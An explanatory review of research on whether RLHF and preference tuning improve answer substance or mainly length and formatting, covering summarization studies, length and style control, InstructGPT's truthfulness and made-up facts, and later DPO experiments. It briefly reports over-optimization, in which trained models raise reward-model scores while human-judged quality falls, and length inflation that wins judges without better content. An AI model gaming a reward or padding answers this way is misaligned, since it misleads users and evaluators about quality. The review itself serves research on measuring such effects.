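# Evidence that RLHF improves the quality of answers beyond length and style

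## What is disputed and how gains from human feedback are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI published studies of the method on summaries in 2020 and on general instructions in 2022, and the method became widely known when ChatGPT appeared.

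Judges usually prefer answers from models trained with RLHF to those from models trained without it, but researchers disagree about why. Answers tend to get longer during RLHF, and they often gain headings, lists and bold text. Judges may be responding to these changes, or to better substance, such as accuracy, coverage, faithfulness to a source, following instructions or working code.

### How the training works

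A language model starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and fragments of web text. A tuned model names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

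The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains to imitate example answers written by people. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in this step to make InstructGPT, a tuned version of its base model GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The next step is for people to compare answers. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Comparisons suit qualities that people recognize at once but could not easily write down as a rule, a point that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) repeats from earlier work.

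The comparisons train a reward model. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, so that it gives each answer a single score, r, where it used to produce text. A standard formula links the scores to people's choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Because only differences matter, the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

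In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labels these answers by hand. That creates a risk of over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while human judgements of quality fall. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

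R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was after SFT, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

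*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like RLHF, it aims for high reward with limited drift, and the term "preference tuning" covers both approaches.

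Human feedback is now sometimes used only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing open reward model and no new human labels, and it includes a length penalty in training.

### What a win rate measures

Gains are usually measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. If judges must choose, a win rate of 50% means the two models are equally preferred. If they can declare a tie, the reported result depends on how ties are counted. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% ties, so the model could be reported as winning about a third of the time or as doing at least as well about two thirds of the time. The result also depends on the judge. Meta's own reward model gave Llama 2 a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as judge.

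A deeper difficulty is that win rates do not distinguish a longer answer that covers more of what the user needed from one that only looks more thorough. Lambert notes that long answers can feel more helpful and even more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model in two ways. Under a standard algorithm, its average answer on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A variant that discounted length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers grew by seven tokens. The variant's gains were comparable to the standard algorithm's or larger, so the scores alone could not have shown which model had padded its answers.

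Length control statistically estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Style control also adjusts for differences in formatting. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), style control lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Such corrections can remove too much. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the right length is part of the task of summarizing, and an answer that is longer because it contains more loses some deserved credit when the lengths are equalized.

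Win rates also depend on which model is the opponent. InstructGPT's largest version won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 and about 73% against an SFT model of the same size. The first figure reflects both SFT and RLHF, while the second reflects only the addition of RLHF. Many of the larger win rates people cite come from comparisons with base models, or with another company's model that also differs in pretraining, so they are weak evidence about the effect of human feedback.

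### Real gains, length, or elicitation

The laboratories that developed RLHF say it improves answers. Stiennon and colleagues checked that their models were not merely relying on length or copying. Ouyang and colleagues reported gains in truthfulness and instruction following. Anthropic's summary of its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants reported improvement on almost all of its language evaluations.

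Meta's researchers also offered an explanation. Many of them began the Llama 2 project preferring SFT because it gives a denser training signal. But human writers vary, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers along with their good ones. It also cannot outperform the best writers. When the team examined 180 examples, they found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, so they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them. They argued that people are more consistent when they compare, so the reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores. People can also recognize an answer better than any they could write, much as someone who cannot paint can still judge paintings. The team concluded that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models.

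The argument is plausible, and it explains how comparisons could carry information that demonstrations lack, but the evidence in *Llama 2* does not fully support the conclusion. To show that the worst answers disappear, the team plotted the shift in the distribution of scores from the SFT model to later RLHF versions, but the training is designed to raise those scores. The human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts, so it remains unclear whether the wins there reflect greater ability.

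Lambert disputes the claim that RLHF is "just style transfer". He argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys, and that people value it for good reason, since a retold story can become a new bestseller. He also argues that RLHF, done well, raises scores on popular evaluations. SFT adjusts a model word by word towards one given answer, whereas RLHF works on whole answers and shows the model what to avoid as well as what is better. But he describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences, with a smaller gain in capability. He says many published models were tuned for chattiness and had scores "anywhere from misleading to meaningless", and that careless preference tuning can harm mathematics and coding. Part of his defence is therefore that style should count as quality, which does not establish whether RLHF also improves substance.

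Style and accuracy are not fully separable, because changing the form of an answer can change whether it is correct. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of tuning that restyles answers and added it to a base model. The model then began answers with phrases such as "To find" and set out its steps in order. In one example from the paper, this structure helped it reach a correct answer that the plain base model missed.

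Critics hold that the gains are mostly length and presentation. Their main source is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over SFT, but allowed that longer answers may be more informative. The team at DatologyAI, a data-curation company, made the claim more strongly in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), writing that length "is most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting". Their own experiments tested how training data affects the length of answers from models that answer questions about images. For RLHF, they rely on earlier evidence, namely the 2023 result and the drop in open RLHF-trained models' scores under length control.

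Other researchers accept that answers improve and ask where the improvement comes from. One possible explanation is elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already had rather than teaching it a new one. OpenAI suggested this when it announced InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), writing that one way to think of the process is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out by prompting. The company's reason was that the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach anything new.

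The mathematics of the drift penalty fits this reading up to a point. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the penalized problem, in which the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The training therefore reweights answers that the SFT model could already have written, but the reweighting can be very large. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 22,000. An answer too rare for any user to have seen in practice could become the usual one, and whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviours more likely from widening the set of behaviours that a model can reach. Under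 that definition, SFT and reinforcement learning can each do either.

The best-known version of the elicitation view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis". In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any RLHF. Human judges then compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They preferred its answer or found the two equal in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% against GPT-4.

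Those figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and the models it was compared with were built on different base models. The figures show that a strong base model can perform well after a little SFT, but not what RLHF would have added to LIMA, because Zhou and colleagues did not train an RLHF version.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models' style and format stopped improving after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while their performance on reasoning tasks kept rising with more data. Lambert argues that the hypothesis is wrong because base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. He expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter training recipes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*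 (2026) reports a similar split in a one-billion-parameter model, where a minimal amount of SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the hypothesis means. They measure how superficial an adaptation is by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. No one can compute the true minimum, so they report the shortest programs they found. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to strong performance. Pretraining made strong performance reachable, but getting the most out of a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, cut that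 length by several orders of magnitude. On this account, post-training makes it much easier to reach abilities the model already has.

Little of this later evidence is specifically about human feedback. The 2024 experiments varied the number of fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning on mathematics used rewards that a program can check, and post-trained models go through several kinds of training. The findings are evidence against the idea that all tuning changes only the style of answers, but they do not show that preference tuning adds ability.

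The dispute is over three questions. The first is whether judges still prefer the tuned model's answers when length and formatting are equal. If they do not, the critics are largely right. The second is whether truthfulness and instruction following improve, which judges' preference for long answers could not cause by itself. The third is whether the model becomes more capable, solving more problems or writing more working code than it did after SFT.

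## Whether the preference survives when length and formatting are held equal

Summaries are a good first test because a tight length limit leaves little room for padding. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, too few for headings or bulleted lists. Paid labelers compared summaries 64,832 times, judging how faithfully each one conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary.

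Without seeing the post, labelers first wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which helped expose ambiguous wording. The researchers also checked the labelers' choices against their own. On one subset, the two groups agreed 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). On the comparisons behind the main results, labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time. Many pairs were evidently close in quality, but the labelers were applying roughly the same standard as the researchers.

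Labelers compared each model's summaries with reference summaries that the original posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times that size, trained to imitate the reference summaries, the figure was 43%. For a feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%. However, the feedback models also wrote longer summaries, often close to the length limit, because labelers tended to prefer longer ones.

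### Setting the lengths equal

To estimate how much of the advantage came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. It predicts the labelers' choice from two things: which model wrote each summary, and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. For models A and B:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a_A − a_B + c · log( length_A / length_B )

P is the probability that labelers prefer A's summary. The terms a_A and a_B represent the quality of each model's summaries apart from length, and c represents how strongly length influences the labelers. After fitting the regression, the team set the length term to zero and converted the remaining terms back into a win rate.

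Stiennon and colleagues do not report c, the coefficient on the log of the length ratio, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A win rate of 70% corresponds to log odds of 0.85. Suppose a model's summaries are 1.25 times as long as the reference summaries and c is 1.02. Length then contributes 1.02 × log(1.25), or 0.23, to the log odds. Subtracting that leaves 0.62, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%.

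Controlling for length lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The team had kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that the lengths overlapped enough for a fair comparison. Within that range, the larger feedback model beat the supervised one at every length.

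When both summaries came from the same model, individual labelers chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. The larger reward model predicted their choices correctly 62% to 71% of the time. In one small sample of the feedback model's own summaries, however, the majority vote of several labelers favored the longer summary 80% of the time.

### Whether the correction is too large or too small

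Controlling for length probably removes some real quality, because summaries that cover more of the important information usually need more words. Labelers also rated summaries out of seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models did better than the supervised ones on all four, with the biggest gain in coverage. The larger feedback model got the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the reference summaries.

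In one post in the paper, a man asks for advice about a date. In the supervised model's summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring. The feedback model's summary is three words longer and adds that this is his first ever date, that it is tomorrow and that they will cycle there. It also ends with "Thanks!", which doesn't help the reader. The regression discounts all these additions at the same rate.

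The models also summarized news articles without any training on news. Labelers gave the larger feedback model an average of 5.25 out of 7 and its supervised counterpart 4.41. The feedback model's summaries were also longer, averaging 175 characters compared with 127. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each model's score rose per 100 extra characters, and at those rates length would account for between a fifth and a half of the difference in score. A model of the same size that had trained on news summaries scored slightly higher, at 5.40, but used 300 characters.

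The reward model had also learned something about meaning. When the team reversed the roles of the people in a summary, which barely changes its length, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time. But the reward model undervalued brevity. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other labelers preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Training hard against an earlier reward model also led to over-optimization, so the good results depend on stopping training in time.

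Another weakness is that the supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback models drew on thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers spend the same time writing summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Some of the feedback models' advantage may therefore come from better data rather than from the use of comparisons.

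For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told labelers to judge each summary by how well it used its own length. A 100-token summary could therefore be rated above a 200-token one if it made better use of its tokens. They report that length then had an insignificant effect on quality, but they give no figure.

The same labelers, who were told to ignore length, both wrote summaries of short book passages and compared them. A six-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as much data, the two approaches performed about equally. Comparing summaries also took labelers about a third as long as writing them. This is good evidence that comparisons add something that more written demonstrations would not, at least once a model has enough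 demonstrations to start from. This assumes that labelers could ignore length as instructed.

Length control can also remove too little, because it leaves other features of style in place. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of vocabulary. They compared the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama to find words that the tuned model uses far more often, such as "underscore" and "nuanced". They then generated pairs of scientific abstracts with the same subject and length, one with many of these words and one with few. Their participants were mostly from Africa, since technology companies often recruit labelers in the Global South.

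Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. For pairs containing "nuanced", the figure was 46.6%, perhaps because the word stood out. Juzek and Ward cannot rule out that other differences in style affected the choices.

The effect is real but small. In log odds, 52.4% is about 0.10, roughly a sixth of the 0.62 for the 65% win rate for Reddit summaries. The comparison is rough because the texts and judges differ. But Juzek and Ward deliberately picked the pairs that differed most in vocabulary, and an effect of that size would explain little of the labelers' preference for the feedback model.

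### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues found a much larger role for length when they trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three open datasets. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group, so that a shift to longer answers could not explain the gain. On WebGPT, a set of general questions, the total gain in reward was 0.82, but only 0.02 at equal length.

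They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length L:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, regardless of content. Simulated judges built from OpenAI's language models compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's. As a further check, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest.

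| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Average tokens, SFT to RLHF | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
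| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Despite being trained on preference data, the reward models did no better than a reward for hitting a target length. Any argument that a raw win rate from a setup like this shows better substance has to account for that result.

This is partly because the reward models were weak. On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with direct human comparisons, the reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. A reward model that has learned little beyond length will mostly reward length. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate, so a modest increase in size does not solve the problem.

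The 2% figure reflects what the reward model rewarded rather than what people would prefer. It also rests on few comparisons at equal length, because few of the SFT model's answers to WebGPT questions were as long as the RLHF model's. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length rose to 15% on WebGPT but fell to 19% on RLCD.

The win rates come from simulated judges, which Singhal and colleagues warn may have length biases. But a bias toward longer answers does not by itself explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, the trained model's answers were also shorter and won more often.

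Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty matters here because it discourages repetitive text, the easiest way to reach a target length. That may have led the model to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, answers grew longer on WebGPT and RLCD and win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the content as well. This weakens the claim that the wins came only from padding, but it does not support the case for human feedback, because the length-only reward used no human preferences.

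The dependence on length varied with the data. On Stack, the team balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers were no more likely to be the preferred ones. The resulting model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and beat standard RLHF in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing failed on RLCD, where the model won only 44% of comparisons, and on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance. A reward model for harmlessness, trained on Anthropic's data, did not favour long answers, and training against it did not lengthen them.

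### Adding formatting to the regression

Chatbot answers have room for headings, lists and bold text, which a 48-token summary does not. Public leaderboards that use style control handle these by adding terms to the regression:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a_A − a_B + c₁ · (difference in length) + c₂ · (difference in headings) + c₃ · (difference in lists) + c₄ · (difference in bold text)

They estimate the coefficients from the votes, set all the differences to zero and rank the models by what remains. The correction can again be too large, since numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow. It can also be too small, since it does not adjust for tone or vocabulary.

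Leaderboards also compare models from different companies, so even a perfect correction for style would not isolate RLHF's contribution. Measuring that requires scores for the same model before and after RLHF.

*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) reports length- and style-controlled scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already had some tuning. Wang trained it further with a standard RLHF algorithm and with a new one. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, the new algorithm raised the raw win rate from 29% to 72%, while answers more than doubled in length. The length-controlled win rate rose from 31% to 49%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the style-controlled score rose only from 2.5 to 3.0.

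The standard algorithm raised the raw AlpacaEval score much less, from 29% to 38%, but scored slightly higher on style-controlled Arena-Hard, at 3.2. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so formatting may not explain the whole difference. But the other algorithm's raw gain of 43 points shrank to 18 once length was held equal, and raw AlpacaEval gains would have been a poor predictor of which algorithm did better on Arena-Hard.

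Gains sometimes survive style control. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Wang's algorithm scored 15.3 on style-controlled Arena-Hard, while the standard algorithm scored 7.7. In *Where and What to Reward?*, style control made little difference. How much of a gain survives depends heavily on the model and the training recipe, so reported win rates can't all be adjusted by the same amount.

### Training that keeps length flat

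Every correction after the fact involves a guess about how judges would have received answers of a different length. A more direct test is to train a model whose answers do not grow. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, from March 2026, researchers did this by multiplying each answer's reward by

1 / ( 1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄ )

where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of a group of answers to the same prompt. They chose multiplication because subtracting a penalty gives the model a shortcut: it can raise its reward by writing less, however bad the answer. In their tests with subtraction, answers shrank quickly and quality fell.

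For chat they set α to just 0.00133. An answer of average length then keeps 99.9% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 99.7%. A difference this small can only matter between answers with nearly the same reward. Yet it stopped answers from growing longer without lowering the reward the model reached, which suggests that the extra length under the standard algorithm had added very little reward.

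This method produced Qwen3-8B's gain of 15.6 points at almost constant length on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated version of the benchmark. It also raised the model's win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 50.2% to 55.8%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, raw scores did not reflect a large difference between the standard algorithm and the length-neutral one. The two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard-Auto, at 85.8 and 85.9, but on length-controlled AlpacaEval the standard algorithm lowered the model's win rate from 40.1% to 33.9%, while the length-neutral one raised it to 44.1%.

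The judges in these tests were language models, and the researchers report no human ratings. They also did not apply style control, so the trained models could have scored higher through formatting or a more confident tone without writing longer answers. Qwen3-8B had already been tuned extensively, so the gain came from a further round of training against a reward model, not from the first step beyond SFT. Because length was held constant, it cannot explain the 15.6-point rise, but preferences shared by the reward model and the automatic judge could explain part of it.

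## Whether InstructGPT became more truthful and better at following instructions

In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare answers and also check specific points in each one, such as whether it obeyed a stated limit or made up a fact. Extra length gives an answer no obvious advantage on these points, and on some it is a disadvantage.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the model

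OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, choosing those who did well on a screening test. The training prompts came from these contractors and from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. The company used 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for comparisons, and 31,000, all from customers, for reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing. The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

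Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers applied in those evaluations.

InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time (± 3 points). When GPT-3 received a "few-shot" prompt, which includes examples of what to do, InstructGPT won 71% of the time (± 4 points). Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt. The prompt reduced InstructGPT's lead over an even split by about two fifths, from 35 points to 21.

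Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, partly because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 continues with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. InstructGPT explains that people went to the moon and took pictures, which answers the request and so is the better response regardless of length.

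Labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced the data. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT evidently learned more than the quirks of a few people. But if most people favour long answers, new labelers will share that bias.

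The researchers report no length control in the main paper or its supplement, although their instructions for the final evaluations told labelers that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling. Without figures for answer lengths, readers cannot estimate how much of the 73% win rate over the SFT model came from length.

### Obeying instructions

Some prompts contained explicit constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT followed them more often than GPT-3 did, and it was less likely to miss the task altogether. Padding can't explain why it followed length limits better, because longer answers are more likely to break them. The model still had trouble with several constraints at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Ouyang and colleagues describe these gains only in comparison with GPT-3, so they are weaker evidence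 about what RLHF added to SFT.

The toxicity results are also better evidence of obedience than of general good behaviour. The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark gives a model the start of a sentence, which may itself be offensive, and measures how toxic the continuation is. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

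InstructGPT also was not significantly less biased than GPT-3. The team tested both models on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks made of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as a mechanic's gender. An unbiased model would assign both versions the same probability. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT assigned them more unequal probabilities.

### Which stage reduced invented facts

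In "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it, the answer should contain only information from the text. Labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers to these tasks and 41% of GPT-3's. Longer answers have more room for made-up information, so length should have worked against InstructGPT here.

However, this comparison combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. When OpenAI announced the models in January 2022, it published separate scores for each stage, combined across model sizes:

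| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The 17.2% for InstructGPT differs from the 21% in the paper, and OpenAI does not explain why. With either figure, the large drop in made-up facts came from SFT, and the rate after RLHF was more than twice as high as after SFT alone. The drop from 41% to 21% is therefore not evidence that RLHF makes a model more faithful to its source, and the higher rate after RLHF suggests, if anything, that it makes a model less faithful.

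Length may explain some of the increase. Labelers marked each answer as a whole, so one invented detail was enough to count against it. Suppose every statement has a 7.8% chance of being invented, independently of the others. Then 7.8% of answers with one statement would contain an invention, compared with 15% of answers with two statements and 22% of answers with three. Answers two or three times as long could produce the whole increase even if each statement were as reliable as before.

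Some evidence suggests that the SFT model's answers were short. Most of its training data consisted of example answers to prompts that labelers wrote themselves, and half of those answers had 18 tokens or fewer. In the toxicity tests, human raters found the SFT model the least toxic of all but liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that these may have been very short or degenerate. Because a model has fewer chances to make things up in short answers, this would weaken the finding. It would not reverse it, since a user of InstructGPT would still have seen made-up facts more often.

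Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model, even though their instructions now put truthfulness first. One reason may be that closed-domain tasks were uncommon. Summarization, extraction and questions about a given text made up about 9% of customers' prompts, so a model could do worse on them and still be preferred overall.

SFT also accounts for nearly all of the fall in toxicity and about three quarters of the gain in suitability for a customer assistant. TruthfulQA is the only measure in the table where most of the gain came with RLHF.

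### How much TruthfulQA improved

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI emphasized scores that counted an answer only if it was both true and informative, so a model could not do well by giving noncommittal answers. The score stayed about the same after SFT and doubled after RLHF.

The automatic scoring exaggerated the gain. In the introduction to their March 2022 preprint, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the results section, which relied on human ratings, they called the improvements "small but significant". In the NeurIPS version, they kept only the second phrase and thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, for pointing out the exaggeration.

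The automatic scores in the supplement show how large the exaggeration could be. By these scores, with the standard question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, the SFT model 27% and InstructGPT 69%, which is a large improvement. The scores in OpenAI's announcement probably also came from automatic metrics, so the doubling in the table is unreliable.

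Human raters still found a smaller gain in truthfulness. The models showed it without being told to be truthful, and it remained significant on questions that the benchmark's creators had not selected to make GPT-3 fail. The smallest InstructGPT was an exception and did slightly worse than GPT-3. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods with confidence.

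Caution of this kind can raise a truthfulness score without making the answers more useful. One test question was what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT's answer stated that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved before suggesting that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

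InstructGPT's answers sometimes contained made-up claims even when they were hedged. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated a statement that there was no clear answer, followed by a description of what "some experts believe" about the benefits. The response mentioned the lack of scientific evidence but did not reject the premise. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

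### Later tests of preference tuning and accuracy

In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained four open models with up to seven billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then applied either PPO or DPO, and measured the models after each stage. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%.

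As with InstructGPT's made-up facts, the result differs by training stage. Most of the drop in truthfulness came from SFT, so it is not strong evidence that learning from comparisons makes models less truthful. A language model also wrote the preferred answers, and raters had judged them for general helpfulness and harmlessness, not for accuracy in particular. Preference tuning did more harm to privacy, as the models were more likely afterward to reveal personal information that a user had asked them to keep secret.

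The models failed to identify 56.8% of immoral actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. But every action in that test was immoral, so a model could improve its score just by labeling more actions immoral.

Multiple-choice questions cannot show what happens as answers get longer. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, instead counted facts with FActScore, an automatic measure that splits an answer into single claims and checks each one. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3,200 human-written answers and then trained it with DPO. The SFT model supplied the preferences by rating its own answers, so this tests preference tuning but not human feedback.

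The DPO model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, which is almost exactly InstructGPT's win rate against its own SFT version. But the share of claims that were correct hardly changed. It fell from 44.7% to 42.3% on biographies, rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on factual questions from AlpacaEval, and fell from 54.4% to 52.9% on a third set of questions.

The answers contained more correct facts, but also more false ones. The table gives the average number of correct and false claims per answer. The last column is for a version of DPO that Lin and colleagues trained on extra pairs in which the more factual answer was preferred.

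| Correct / false claims per answer | After SFT | Standard DPO | DPO with factual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Factual questions from AlpacaEval | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 23.1 / 28.7 |
| Other knowledge questions | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 23.3 |

With standard DPO, answers to the AlpacaEval questions grew by 64% and contained 37% more correct claims and 19% more false ones. That is an improvement for readers who can check the claims, but readers who trust all of them take away more errors.

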